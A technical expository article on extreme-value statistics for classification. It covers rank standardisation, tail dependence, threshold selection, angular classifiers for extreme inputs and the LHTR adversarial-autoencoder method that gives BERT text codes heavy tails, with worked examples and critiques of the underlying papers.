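The coordinates of real data are rarely standard Pareto. If one coordinate records a weight in grams and another a weight in kilograms, the norm depends almost entirely on the first. Changing the units fixes this, but it doesn't help if the tail indices differ. Suppose the first coordinate exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t$ and the second with probability $1/t^2$. At $t = 100$ these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001, so about 99% of the extremes come from the first coordinate, and the share keeps growing with $t$. In the limit the angular measure is concentrated on the direction of the first axis and has no information about how the second coordinate behaves when it is unusually large.

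The standard solution is to replace each coordinate $X_j$ with

$$V_j = \frac{1}{1 - F_j(X_j)},$$

where $F_j(x)$ is the probability that the coordinate is at most $x$. A value that only one input in 1,000 exceeds becomes 1,000. The result is standard Pareto for any continuous distribution.

Since nobody knows $F_j$ exactly, statisticians estimate it from ranks. In the version that Clémençon, Jalalzai and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications*, the value with rank $R$ among $n$ becomes $1/(1 - R/(n+1))$. With five points, the smallest value becomes 1.2 and the others become 1.5, 2, 3 and 6:

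| Point | Original coordinates | Standardised coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.02) | (1.2, 1.2) |
| B | (7, 0.90) | (1.5, 6) |
| C | (8, 0.05) | (2, 3) |
| D | (20, 0.04) | (3, 2) |
| E | (400, 0.03) | (6, 1.5) |

If the norm is the largest coordinate, B ranks fourth of five on the original scale, although its second coordinate is 18 times larger than the next largest second coordinate. After standardisation, B ties with E for first.

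Standardisation also weakens the theory's assumption. Clémençon and Sabourin explain that a vector may not be regularly varying on its original scale and still become so once standardised, as long as its extremes converge to a limit when each coordinate is scaled separately. This is true even of a Gaussian vector. Standardisation makes every coordinate heavy-tailed by construction, so the only remaining assumption is about how the coordinates behave together. Heavy tails in rank-transformed codes therefore don't show whether the encoder produced heavy tails.

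The rank transform also has drawbacks. It discards the distances between values, so E's standardised coordinates would be the same if its first coordinate were 21 instead of 400. A new input beyond the training range gets the value $n+1$, which is 6 here, whether its coordinate is 500 or 5 million. Errors in the standardised values grow towards the tail. If the true probability of exceeding a value is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.002, the standardised value is 500 instead of 1,000, whereas the same error near the median changes 2 to about 1.996. The transform also treats only large positive values as extreme, so a coordinate of −400 would be mapped to a value near 1.

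### Do the coordinates become large together?

The basic measure of dependence in the tail is the coefficient

$$\chi = \lim_{t\to\infty} P(V_2 > t \mid V_1 > t),$$

the limiting probability that one standardised coordinate is extreme given that another is. If $\chi$ is positive, the two coordinates are asymptotically dependent. If it is zero, they are asymptotically independent. When this holds for every pair, the angular measure lies entirely on the axes, so a vector with a very large norm has, in the limit, one huge coordinate and others that are negligible beside it.

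Coordinates can be asymptotically independent and still be strongly related at every level anyone is likely to observe. Two Gaussian variables, for example, are asymptotically independent at any correlation below 1, as Gudendorf and Segers (2009) recount in *Extreme-Value Copulas*, a survey of models for joint extremes.

The multivariate logistic distribution lets us vary the dependence with a single parameter $\delta$, which is above 0 and at most 1:

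$$P(X_1 \leq x_1, \dots, X_d \leq x_d) = \exp\left\{-\left(\sum_{j=1}^d x_j^{-1/\delta}\right)^{\delta}\right\}, \qquad x_j > 0.$$

LHTR pushes its codes towards this distribution with $\delta = 0.9$. The formula in the appendix of the LHTR paper omits the minus sign in $-1/\delta$. Without it, the expression falls as the thresholds rise, which a cumulative probability cannot do.

Each coordinate is at most $t$ with probability $e^{-1/t}$, so it exceeds a large $t$ with probability close to $1/t$. Two coordinates both exceed $t$ with probability

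$$1 - 2e^{-1/t} + e^{-2^\delta/t} \approx \frac{2 - 2^\delta}{t}.$$

Dividing by $1/t$ gives $\chi = 2 - 2^\delta$. At $\delta = 1$ the coordinates are independent, and as $\delta$ approaches 0 they become identical. The same formula leads to two other ways of seeing what $\delta$ does:

| $\delta$ | $\chi$ for any pair | Extremes of a pair in which neither coordinate is over three times the other | Average number of 150 coordinates above a high threshold, when at least one is |
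|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 11% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 63% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | over 99.9% | 91 |

The middle column uses the sum of the two coordinates as the norm. At $\delta = 0.9$, most extreme vectors therefore lie close to an axis. Jalalzai and colleagues call this setting near asymptotic independence.

The logistic model's single parameter is convenient, but *Likelihood estimators for multivariate extremes* (2014) criticises the model as inflexible, especially in high dimensions, because its dependence is symmetric. Every pair of coordinates has the same $\chi$, so the model can't represent, for example, one group of coordinates that become large together while another group stays separate.

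We often can't tell from data which kind of dependence we have. Suppose a Gaussian pair has correlation 0.5 and a logistic pair has $\delta = 0.9$. When the first coordinate is in its top 1%, the second is in its own top 1% with probability 13% for the Gaussian pair and 14% for the logistic pair, so telling the two apart would take many thousands of observations. In the top 0.01%, the probabilities are 2.3% and 13%. Further out, the Gaussian probability continues to fall towards zero, while the logistic one has reached its limit. In the top quarter, the Gaussian pair has the higher probability, at 48% against 34%.

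This makes the extrapolation above inaccurate for the Gaussian pair. If we observed how often both coordinates are in their top 1% and divided by 100 to estimate how often both are in their top 0.01%, the result would be about 5.5 times too high. The theory correctly gives joint extremes a limit measure of zero, but this is of little practical use. *Extremal dependence* (2011) describes a second coefficient, $\eta$, for such cases. The probability that both coordinates exceed $t$ falls roughly as $t^{-1/\eta}$, with $\eta = 1$ under asymptotic dependence and $\eta = 1/2$ for independent coordinates. For the Gaussian pair $\eta$ is 0.75, so the probability falls roughly as $t^{-1.33}$, faster than the $t^{-1}$ we assumed when dividing by 100.

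### How many points count as extreme?

The approximation becomes accurate as the threshold goes to infinity, but the theory doesn't give a threshold at which it is accurate enough. In practice, people choose $k$ and use the $k$ largest of $n$ observations. A small $k$ causes a large random error, or variance, because few points are used, while a large $k$ causes a systematic error, or bias, because it includes points that aren't far enough out to follow the limit.

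The Hill estimator, a standard way to estimate $\gamma$ for heavy tails, shows both effects. It averages the logarithms of the ratios between each of the $k$ largest values and the next one down:

$$\hat\gamma(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}.$$

If the five largest values are 40, 25, 16, 12.5 and 10, the estimate with $k = 4$ is $(1.39 + 0.92 + 0.47 + 0.22)/4 = 0.75$, which corresponds to a tail index of 1.33. For an exact Pareto distribution, the standard deviation of the estimate is $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$, so the error is about 50% of the true value with $k = 4$ and about 1% with $k = 10{,}000$.

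With an exact Pareto distribution there is no bias, and using all the data is best. The slowly converging variable from earlier, which exceeds $t$ with probability $(1+\ln t)/t$, gives a different picture. Its true $\gamma$ is 1, and with a million observations the errors are roughly as follows:

| Threshold | Points above it ($k$) | Bias | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 330,000 | +0.30 | 0.002 |
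| 1,000 | 7,900 | +0.13 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | +0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 125 | +0.08 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | +0.07 | 0.26 |

About 1,000 points, one in a thousand, is the best choice in this table, and the error is still around 10%. Using the top quarter would give a bias of about 0.27, with a random error so small that the wrong answer would look very precise. The best $k$ depends on how quickly the distribution approaches its limit, and that speed is unknown in practice.

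Lederer and colleagues look for a $k$ that is good enough rather than optimal. They bound the error of the Hill estimator by a random part, which they can write down, and an unknown bias. Their rule chooses $k$ from a short list of candidates using only the random part, and they prove that the resulting error is comparable to that of the candidate that best balances the two parts. But the value of that candidate and the size of the error remain unknown, and they conjecture that no universal method can determine them without further assumptions.

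For vectors, the threshold must also be high enough for the angle to be independent of the norm, and a threshold that suits the norm alone may be too low. To find the lowest threshold above which the two look independent, Wan and Davis test each candidate by computing the distance covariance between norm and angle among the points above it. Under suitable conditions, this measure is zero only if the two are independent, whereas an ordinary correlation can miss nonlinear relationships. They repeat the test on random subsamples and average the p-values. *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (2023), which uses the method, explains that the average should be about 0.5 if norm and angle are independent and closer to 0 if they aren't. The test can reject a threshold but can't prove that one is high enough, and it has less power when few points remain.

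Error bounds for the angular measure have the same structure. Clémençon and Sabourin review one that combines a $1/\sqrt{k}$ term, up to logarithmic factors, with a bias that has no general formula. The bound covers only sets of directions that stay away from the axes and from the other faces where some coordinate is zero. For a distribution such as the logistic with $\delta = 0.9$, most extreme vectors point close to those faces, in directions the bound does not cover.

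Jalalzai and colleagues say that there is no absolute answer to how $k$ should be chosen, and they leave the problem outside the scope of their work. They use the top quarter, which is high by the standards of the table above but would be reasonable for the norm if the codes followed the logistic distribution exactly. The largest coordinate of such a code exceeds $t$ with probability $1 - e^{-c/t}$, where $c = d^\delta$. Doubling the threshold for the top quarter would therefore leave 54% of the extremes, close to the limiting 50%. Codes that follow the distribution only approximately could be much further from their limit at the same threshold, or have no limit at all.

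## What does the best classifier look like far from the origin?

If both classes have heavy tails with the same tail index, and neither disappears from the extreme region, the best label for a code far from the origin depends only on its direction. Jalalzai and colleagues proved this in 2018 under one further condition on how the label probability behaves far out. A classifier for the extreme region can therefore learn from direction alone.

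### Tail risk in the limit

In symbols, the tail risk of a rule $g$ above the threshold $t$ is

$$L_t(g) = P\big(Y \neq g(X) \,\big|\, \|X\| > t\big).$$

A rule that does well above one threshold may do badly above a higher one, where there is little or no training data. Jalalzai and colleagues therefore try to minimise the upper limit of the tail risk, $L_\infty(g) = \limsup_{t\to\infty} L_t(g)$. They use the upper limit because the tail risk of an arbitrary rule may not converge. The Bayes classifier minimises $L_\infty$ because it has the lowest tail risk above every threshold, but it is unknown. The goal is to find a simpler rule that does equally well in the limit.

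The framework makes three assumptions:

- Each class is regularly varying with tail index 1. The two classes have angular measures $\Phi_+$ and $\Phi_-$, which may differ.
- The share of positive inputs above $t$ converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the overall share of positives and $S$ is the set of all directions, the limit is $p\,\Phi_+(S)/\big(p\,\Phi_+(S) + (1-p)\,\Phi_-(S)\big)$. This follows from the first assumption if the tails of both classes are on comparable scales.
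- The probability $\eta(x)$ that an input at $x$ is positive converges to a continuous function of the angle, $\eta_\infty(\Theta(x))$. The largest gap between the two over all $x$ with norm above $t$ must shrink to zero as $t$ grows.

Whether learned codes satisfy these assumptions is a separate question.

### Why the norm cancels

The argument is easiest to follow when each class has a density. With a tail index of 1, the probability of a norm above $r$ falls as $1/r$, so the density of the norm falls as $1/r^2$. In $d$ dimensions this probability spreads over a surface whose area grows as $r^{d-1}$. At a distant point with norm $r$ and angle $\theta$, the density of the positive class is therefore about $r^{-(d+1)} q_+(\theta)$, and the density of the negative class is about $r^{-(d+1)} q_-(\theta)$. By Bayes' rule,

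$$\eta(r\theta) \approx \frac{p\, r^{-(d+1)} q_+(\theta)}{p\, r^{-(d+1)} q_+(\theta) + (1-p)\, r^{-(d+1)} q_-(\theta)} = \frac{p\,q_+(\theta)}{p\,q_+(\theta) + (1-p)\,q_-(\theta)}.$$

The power of $r$ cancels, leaving a function of the angle. The same happens with any other tail index that both classes share.

The rule that labels $x$ positive when $\eta_\infty(\Theta(x))$ is at least 1/2 is an angular classifier, meaning that its label depends only on the angle. It is therefore scale-invariant, so multiplying a code by a factor above 1 doesn't change its label. In the limit, this rule is as good as the Bayes classifier. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a threshold beyond which $\eta$ and $\eta_\infty$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Beyond it, the two rules can disagree at a point only if $\eta$ and $\eta_\infty$ lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so $\eta$ must be within $\varepsilon$ of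 1/2 there. Choosing the less likely label at such a point raises the probability of an error by $|2\eta - 1|$, which is at most $2\varepsilon$. The angular rule's tail risk is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ above the lowest possible one.

The lowest possible tail risk itself converges to the average of $\min(\eta_\infty, 1-\eta_\infty)$ over the limiting distribution of angles. This is usually above zero.

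### An example with two coordinates

Take codes with two non-negative coordinates and use their sum as the norm. The angle is then described by $w$, the first coordinate's share of the sum, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the classes are equally common and that their norms have the same distribution. Among long codes, $w$ has density $2w$ in the positive class and $2(1-w)$ in the negative class. The probability of a positive label is

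$$\eta_\infty(w) = \frac{2w}{2w + 2(1-w)} = w.$$

The best boundary is at $w = 1/2$, so a code is positive if its first coordinate is the larger one. The code (90, 10) is positive with probability 90%, and so is (9,000, 1,000). Averaged over the two classes, $w$ is uniform, so the lowest possible tail risk is

$$\int_0^1 \min(w, 1-w)\,dw = \frac{1}{4}.$$

More data cannot reduce this 25% error. Moving the boundary to 0.6 raises it only to 26%, because labels near 1/2 are almost coin tosses.

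If we use the largest coordinate as the norm instead, the best boundary stays at $w = 1/2$ but the lowest tail risk falls to 2/9, or about 22%. This norm gives more weight to directions near the axes, where the labels are easier to predict. The choice of norm doesn't affect the best rule in the limit, but tail risks are comparable only if they use the same norm.

We standardise each coordinate using both classes together, because we don't know the label of a new input. A referee of Jalalzai and colleagues asked whether this puts each class on the right scale separately. It doesn't in the example, where if the first coordinate exceeds a large $t$ with probability $1/t$ overall, it does so with probability $4/(3t)$ in the positive class and $2/(3t)$ in the negative class. This is harmless because, as Clémençon and Sabourin note, the proof still works if the ratio of the two classes' scales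 converges to any positive, finite number.

### Two Gaussian classes

Now suppose that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and with centres $m_+$ and $m_-$. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels, are

$$\ln\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} = (m_+ - m_-)^\top \Sigma^{-1} x + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Along almost every ray from the origin, they grow or fall in proportion to the norm. For example, equally common classes centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, have log-odds of $2x_1$, just like the earlier pair of bell curves centred on 1 and −1. Rising confidence is correct here too, and the tail risk of the best rule falls to zero.

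In the heavy-tailed example, the same behaviour is wrong. Suppose a linear layer uses a multiple of $x_1 - x_2$ as its score and gives the correct probability of 90% for the positive label at (9, 1). At (90, 10) the true probability is still 90%, but the layer's score is ten times larger, so its probability differs from 1 by $3 \times 10^{-10}$. Its average logarithmic loss there is 2.2, compared with 0.33 for a classifier that reports 90%.

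The labels, however, are the same in both cases. The linear layer labels both codes positive, which is the best choice, and in this Gaussian example the best label also depends only on direction. Scaling an input never changes the label from a linear layer without constant terms. An ordinary ReLU network's label also stops changing far enough out along almost every ray, because one class's score ends up growing fastest. So getting the labels right doesn't require a new kind of network. The theorem matters for the confidence, which should level off, and for the choice of training data, since a network that fits the bulk may settle on the wrong label in a given direction. The confidence of Kristiadi and colleagues' Bayesian networks also levels off, but the level depends on how uncertain the weights are and would match $\eta_\infty$ only by coincidence.

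### Training on the largest points

The training method of Jalalzai and colleagues has four steps:

1. Standardise each coordinate by its ranks.
2. Keep the $k$ training points with the largest norms.
3. Divide each of these points by its norm.
4. Train a classifier on the resulting $k$ angles and their labels.

The classifier applies only to new inputs whose norm exceeds the smallest of the $k$ norms, so another rule has to label the rest. Because the angles lie in a bounded set, even a new input far beyond all the training data usually has an angle close to one the classifier was trained on.

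The error bound compares the trained rule with the best possible one above the same threshold. With high probability, the excess tail risk is at most a term of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, plus a smaller term of order $1/k$, plus the model bias. The model bias is how much worse the best angular rule in the chosen family performs than the Bayes classifier. The $1/\sqrt{k}$ term grows with the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way, and contains a constant of unspecified value. The printed theorem also omits a factor of 2 that its proof introduces.

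Clémençon and Sabourin quote a later inequality with explicit constants, which we can apply to the two-coordinate example. We fix the threshold on the norm in advance and consider the rules that label a code positive if $w$ exceeds some cut-off. This family has a VC dimension of 1, the lowest of any useful family.

| | $k = 100$ | $k = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{k}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Bound on the excess tail risk, with 95% probability | 1.6 | 0.18 |
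| Expected excess in the example (large-sample approximation) | 0.012 | 0.0006 |

With 100 points the bound is useless, because it is at least 1 and no probability exceeds 1. With 10,000 points it guarantees a tail risk of at most 43%, compared with 25% for the best possible classifier and 50% for guessing. In both cases, the expected excess over the best possible risk is far smaller than the bound allows. The bound holds for every distribution, including much less favourable ones, so it is better evidence for how errors shrink with more points than for how large they are.

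These figures don't include the bias from a low threshold, because the example follows the limit exactly. Clémençon and colleagues calculate that this bias is of order $k/n$ for one heavy-tailed distribution, the multivariate Cauchy. Ignoring constants, using the top quarter of 40,000 points gives a random error of about 0.01 and a bias of about 0.25, while using the 200 largest gives a random error of about 0.07 and a bias of about 0.005.

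### The 2018 experiments

Jalalzai and colleagues tested the method with two standard classifiers, a random forest of 200 trees and a nearest-neighbour rule that takes a vote among the five closest training points. They trained an angular version of each on the 100 largest training points and an ordinary version on all the training data in its original form. They compared the error rates on test points above the training threshold, and on smaller and smaller subsets of these points, down to the most extreme 30%.

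They used three kinds of data:

- **Logistic data.** Both classes follow the logistic distribution in four dimensions, with $\delta = 0.1$ for the positive class and 0.5 for the negative class. Each of ten simulated datasets has 10,000 training points and 100,000 test points.
- **Clover data.** The points lie in the plane and follow a heavy-tailed distribution shaped like a clover leaf. The negative class has the same distribution, rotated (by 45 degrees in the example that the authors plot).
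- **Ecoli data.** This real dataset describes 336 proteins by seven numerical features, and the task is to say whether a protein belongs to one particular location in the cell. A third of the data serves as the test set.

In all three, the angular versions had lower error rates on the extreme test points, and they kept this advantage as the test region moved outwards and the ordinary versions got worse. The paper shows the error rates only as boxplots, on axes that run from about 5% to 20% for the logistic data and from about 20% to 60% for the clover data.

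Ordinary nearest-neighbour rules can go wrong far from the origin. Suppose the training data contain a negative point at (10, 20) and a positive one at (200, 100), and a new input lies at (1,000, 2,000). The new input has the same direction as the negative point, but it is closer to the positive one because the positive point is farther from the origin.

The simulated classes are regularly varying by construction, so the simulations show that the method works when its assumptions hold. Only the Ecoli experiment uses real data, and it is a weak test of behaviour in the tail. The 100 "extremes" make up 45% of the 224 training proteins. About 50 test proteins would lie above the threshold and about 15 in the most extreme subset, where one mistake changes the error rate by nearly 7 percentage points.

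The comparison also changes the standardisation, the selection of large points and the division by the norm all at once. An ordinary forest trained on the same 100 points, or an angular forest trained on all the points, would have helped to separate their effects. One referee described the method as "just learning a classifier by sub-sampling instances with large values". After the authors replied, this referee raised the score to a weak accept but still considered the experiments weaker than the theory. Another referee found it strange to test a bound based on VC dimension with these two classifiers. Nearest-neighbour rules can produce arbitrarily complicated boundaries, so the bound doesn't cover them.

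### Later extensions

The 2018 algorithm uses ranks to estimate each coordinate's distribution, but the analysis leaves out the error from this step. Clémençon and colleagues accounted for that error in 2021 and kept the $1/\sqrt{k}$ rate up to logarithmic factors. The constants in their bound are large. With two coordinates, the largest coordinate as the norm and $k = 10{,}000$, the bound on the difference between the estimated and true risks is at least 1.7, while the risk itself can't exceed 2.

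Like the bound for the angular measure, their guarantee covers only angles whose coordinates all exceed a cut-off $\tau$. This excludes angles close to the axes and the other faces, where most extreme codes under LHTR's target distribution lie. The bound grows roughly as $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ as $\tau$ shrinks. The error of the estimated angular measure showed the same pattern in simulations with 10,000 points and $k = 100$, so the restriction isn't just a convenience for the proof.

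A classifier's settings, such as the strength of a penalty, are usually tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, rotating the parts. In *Cross-validation for Extreme Value Analysis*, Aghbalou, Bertail and colleagues (2022) proved an error bound of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ for cross-validation when only the extremes count. Rescaling an ordinary error bound gives one of order $\sqrt{n}/k$. With a million inputs and $k = 1{,}000$, the rescaled bound equals 1, which is uninformative, while the new one is about 0.03. The new bound makes it possible to choose the penalty in an angular logistic regression from a finite list.

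Aghbalou and colleagues call their results sanity checks, because they don't show that cross-validation estimates the tail risk better than the training error does. Their theory also holds the fraction of extremes fixed and doesn't address the bias. It therefore doesn't justify using cross-validation to choose $k$, although the 2018 work suggests doing so.

The same reasoning applies when the target is a number instead of a label. Clémençon, Huet and Sabourin (2024), in *On Regression in Extreme Regions*, assume that the target is bounded. They also assume that, among inputs with a large norm, the angle and the target have a joint limiting distribution that is independent of the norm. The best prediction in the limit then depends only on the angle. They need the true regression function to converge to this limit only on average, while the classification theorem requires uniform convergence.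 They also allow negative coordinates, which the 2018 theory excludes.

In one of their examples, they predict a missing coordinate from the others. Because the missing coordinate is unbounded, they predict its share of the whole vector's norm. Suppose the norm is the sum of the coordinates, and the known coordinates are 60 and 20. If the predicted share is 20%, the missing coordinate is $0.2 \times 80/0.8 = 20$. They prove a $1/\sqrt{k}$ bound for the random error and give conditions under which the difference between the risk above a finite threshold and the limiting risk disappears for all functions in the chosen family at once.

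With many coordinates, even a linear function of the angle can overfit. Clémençon and Sabourin's XLASSO therefore penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, as in the Lasso, which sets many weights to zero. XLASSO is a regression method, and its guarantee assumes that the target becomes linear in the angle far out. The part of the required penalty that comes from random noise is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(4d/\delta)/(2k)}$, where $\delta$ is now the allowed probability of failure. For $d = 150$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.22 with $k = 100$ and 0.022 with $k = 10{,}000$. Having 100 times as many coordinates would increase it by only 22%, so the number of extremes matters much more than the number of coordinates.

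### When the norm still matters

If the tail indices differ, the class with the heavier tail eventually takes over, and the best rule in the limit assigns every extreme input to it. Jalalzai and colleagues exclude this case as uninteresting. But at realistic thresholds neither the limiting rule nor any other angular rule may be adequate. Change the two-coordinate example so that the positive class has a tail index of 1.2 and the negative class keeps its index of 1. The odds of a positive label at norm $r$ become

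$$\frac{w}{1-w} \times 1.2\, r^{-0.2}.$$

The best boundary is at $w = 0.68$ when the norm is 100 and at $w = 0.84$ when it is 10,000. An angular classifier trained mostly on codes with norms near 100 would label a code with $w = 0.75$ positive whatever its norm, which is wrong when the norm is 10,000.

Such a difference is hard to detect. With 100 extremes from each class, the Hill estimates of $1/\alpha$ would differ by about 0.17 on average, with a standard error of 0.13, so many datasets with these tail indices would look compatible with equal indices.

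Equal tail indices aren't sufficient either. Suppose a negative input exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t$ and a positive one with probability $1/(t \ln t)$ for large $t$. Both classes have a tail index of 1. If they are equally common overall, positives make up 18% of inputs above 100 and 10% of those above 10,000, and their share keeps falling towards zero. The framework therefore also requires the two classes' scales to be comparable.

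Even when all the assumptions hold, the label probability may converge slowly. If the odds in the original example are $\frac{w}{1-w}(1 + 5/\ln r)$, the best boundary approaches $w = 1/2$ as the norm $r$ grows, but it is at 0.32 for a norm of 100, 0.39 for 10,000 and 0.44 for 100 million. A classifier trained at one distance is slightly wrong at a larger one, and collecting more data at the first distance doesn't help.

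Finally, the label may depend on the norm even when both classes are regularly varying. Suppose the norm is standard Pareto and independent of the angle, and an input is positive if the integer part of its norm is even. Both classes are then regularly varying with index 1, and their shares in the tail converge to one half. A classifier that uses the norm makes no mistakes, while every angular classifier has a tail risk of 50% in the limit. The third assumption excludes this case, because the label probability keeps jumping between 0 and 1 as the norm grows and never approaches a function of the angle.

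Real labels are unlikely to alternate like this, but they could plausibly depend on the norm in a gradual way. To test for this, we can train a classifier on both the norm and the angle of the extreme training points and check whether including the norm improves its predictions. Clémençon and colleagues similarly measure the norm's importance as a predictor when they choose $k$ for regression. This test can reveal a dependence within the range of the data, but we may not notice a slow drift there, like the one from 0.68 to 0.84, even if it changes labels farther out.

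## How is a network trained to produce a heavy-tailed code?

LHTR trains an encoder to produce codes that follow a heavy-tailed distribution chosen in advance and that classifiers can use to predict the labels. Jalalzai and colleagues developed it because BERT's vectors don't meet the assumptions under which the best label for a point far from the origin depends only on its angle.

Ranking BERT's coordinates, as in the 2018 method, would also give each of them a heavy tail, without any training. But a rank transform works on one coordinate at a time and ignores the labels, while an encoder can combine coordinates and be trained to arrange the codes so that the two classes are easier to separate. The experiments don't include an angular classifier on rank-transformed BERT vectors, so we don't know how much the learned code improves on the rank transform.

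### Matching codes to a chosen distribution

*Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique that LHTR uses to shape its codes. An autoencoder is an encoder followed by a decoder, a second network that reconstructs the input from the code. Makhzani and colleagues added a discriminator, a network that takes a vector and outputs the probability that it is a sample from the target distribution rather than a code. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the encoder so that its codes get higher probabilities from the discriminator.

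For example, suppose that 10% of samples from the target lie in some region but only 1% of the codes do. The best discriminator whose only input is whether a vector lies in this region outputs 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91 inside it and 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99) = 0.48 elsewhere. Moving codes into the region therefore raises the discriminator's output for them. Once the region also contains 10% of the codes, the best output is 1/2 everywhere, and moving codes no longer raises it.

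The technique needs only samples from the target, whereas variational autoencoders, an older way of shaping codes, penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target and so need a formula for its density. Needing only samples is convenient for LHTR because a logistic distribution with 150 coordinates has an unwieldy density but is easy to sample. One draws a single positive number $S$ from a stable distribution with index $\delta$, draws an independent exponential number $E_j$ for each coordinate, and sets $X_j = (S/E_j)^\delta$. A very small $E_j$ makes one coordinate huge, while a very large $S$ makes all of them large. With $\delta = 0.9$, most huge coordinates come from a small $E_j$, so coordinates tend to be huge one at a time.

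Makhzani and colleagues matched codes of handwritten digits to a Gaussian, a mixture of ten Gaussians and a spiral known as a swiss roll. In two dimensions, the match looked better than a variational autoencoder's, which left gaps. None of these targets has a heavy tail, and a two-dimensional plot shows little about how well the technique works in 150 dimensions.

They also point out that when an encoder always gives the same input the same code, as LHTR's does, all the randomness in the codes comes from the finite training set, so the distribution of the codes may not be smooth. Adding random noise to the encoder made little difference to their results, but they measured the likelihood of test images, which gives little information about the rare codes in a tail.

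*Learning Priors for Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) describes a variant in which another network learns to turn a hand-chosen target into one that fits the data better. LHTR keeps its target fixed, because a target that adapts to the data could lose its heavy tail.

### The three terms of the objective

Let $Z$ be the code of an input, $q$ the distribution of the codes and $p$ the target distribution. LHTR looks for an encoder and two classifiers, $g_{\text{ext}}$ for the extreme region and $g_{\text{bulk}}$ for the rest, that minimise

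$$\rho_1\, P\big(Y \neq g_{\text{ext}}(Z),\ \|Z\| \geq t\big) + \rho_2\, P\big(Y \neq g_{\text{bulk}}(Z),\ \|Z\| < t\big) + \rho_3\, D_{JS}(q, p).$$

The first two terms count the errors in each region. They train the encoder to place codes so that each classifier can separate the classes in its region. If these were the only terms, the encoder could, for example, give every code nearly the same norm, and which codes fell in the top quarter by norm would be close to arbitrary.

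The third term, the Jensen–Shannon distance, pushes the codes towards the target. It is the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, from $p$ and from $q$ to their equal mixture:

$$D_{JS}(q,p) = \tfrac12 KL\big(p \,\big\|\, \tfrac{p+q}{2}\big) + \tfrac12 KL\big(q \,\big\|\, \tfrac{p+q}{2}\big).$$

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and $\ln 2$ if they don't overlap. The densities are unknown, so LHTR estimates it with the discriminator $D$. If $D$ could be any function, then

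$$\sup_D \Big\{ E_p[\ln D(Z)] + E_q[\ln(1 - D(Z))] \Big\} = 2 D_{JS}(q,p) - 2\ln 2.$$

The best $D$ is $p/(p+q)$, as in the example above, and substituting it gives the right-hand side. A real discriminator is a network with limited size and training, so in practice the left-hand side is an underestimate.

The third term determines how many codes lie far out, but not which ones. Suppose the input is a single number drawn from a bell curve centered at 0. An encoder can match the target exactly by sending either large positive inputs or large negative inputs far out. Which ones it sends depends on the classification terms and the random starting weights. Two training runs on the same reviews could therefore make different reviews extreme, which may partly explain why the paper found no feature of meaning that the extreme reviews share.

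### One training step

Training repeats the following step until the networks stop changing, with a new batch of $m$ reviews each time. This is the order in the algorithm that Jalalzai and colleagues give:

1. Compute the codes of the $m$ reviews, and draw $m$ samples from the target.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it gives higher probabilities to the samples and lower ones to the codes.
3. Sort the codes by norm. The top quarter of the batch counts as extreme.
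4. Adjust the extreme classifier to lower its average logarithmic loss on the top quarter.
5. Adjust the bulk classifier in the same way on the other three quarters.
6. Adjust the encoder to lower the sum of the two classification losses, weighted by $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and the average of $-\ln D$ over the codes, weighted by $\rho_3$.

After training, LHTR computes the codes of all training reviews, sorts them by norm again, and sets $t$ to the norm that separates the top quarter from the rest. It then applies this threshold to new reviews.

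Training uses no fixed threshold, so a review near the boundary may train the extreme classifier in one batch and the bulk classifier in another. In a batch of 100, the algorithm always takes the top 25 codes as extreme, although the number above the overall top-quarter threshold typically differs from 25 by about 4.

The sorting also limits what the encoder can learn. The algorithm holds the division into extreme and bulk fixed when it computes each adjustment to the encoder. An adjustment can move a review across the boundary, but the gradient doesn't reflect whether crossing would help.

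The last step differs slightly from the stated objective. To minimise the estimated Jensen–Shannon distance directly, the encoder would have to lower $\ln(1-D)$, the loss that *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders* (2017) gives for adversarial autoencoders. LHTR lowers $-\ln D$ instead. Both losses fall as $D$ rises, but $-\ln D$ has a much larger gradient when the discriminator easily recognises the codes. At $D = 0.01$, its gradient with respect to the discriminator's score (the output before conversion to a probability) is 99 times larger. The encoder can therefore learn faster early on, when its codes are far from the target.

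### Settings

The table gives the settings for the review experiments.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| BERT | fixed, with an output of 768 numbers |
| Encoder | layers of 384, 200 and 150 numbers |
| Classifiers | two networks of the same structure, each turning 150 numbers into one |
| Target | logistic distribution with $\delta = 0.9$ |
| Norm | largest coordinate (infinity norm) |
| Extreme fraction | 1/4 |
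| Weights | $\rho_1 = 4/3$, $\rho_2 = 4$, $\rho_3 = 0.01$ |

The authors don't report the discriminator's layer sizes, which someone repeating the experiments would need to choose.

The algorithm gives extreme inputs no extra weight in the loss. It averages the loss within each region before it applies the weights. In a batch of 100 reviews, each of the 25 extreme ones has a weight of (4/3)/25, or about 0.053, and each of the 75 others has the same weight, 4/75. Any benefit for the extremes must therefore come from the shape of the code and from the separate classifier.

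In the first formula above, the same weights multiply probabilities over all inputs, so a mistake in the bulk would instead count three times as much as a mistake on an extreme input. If we swapped the two weights in that formula, the error rates of the two regions would count equally, since $4 \times 1/4$ and $4/3 \times 3/4$ are both 1. This may be the intended weighting.

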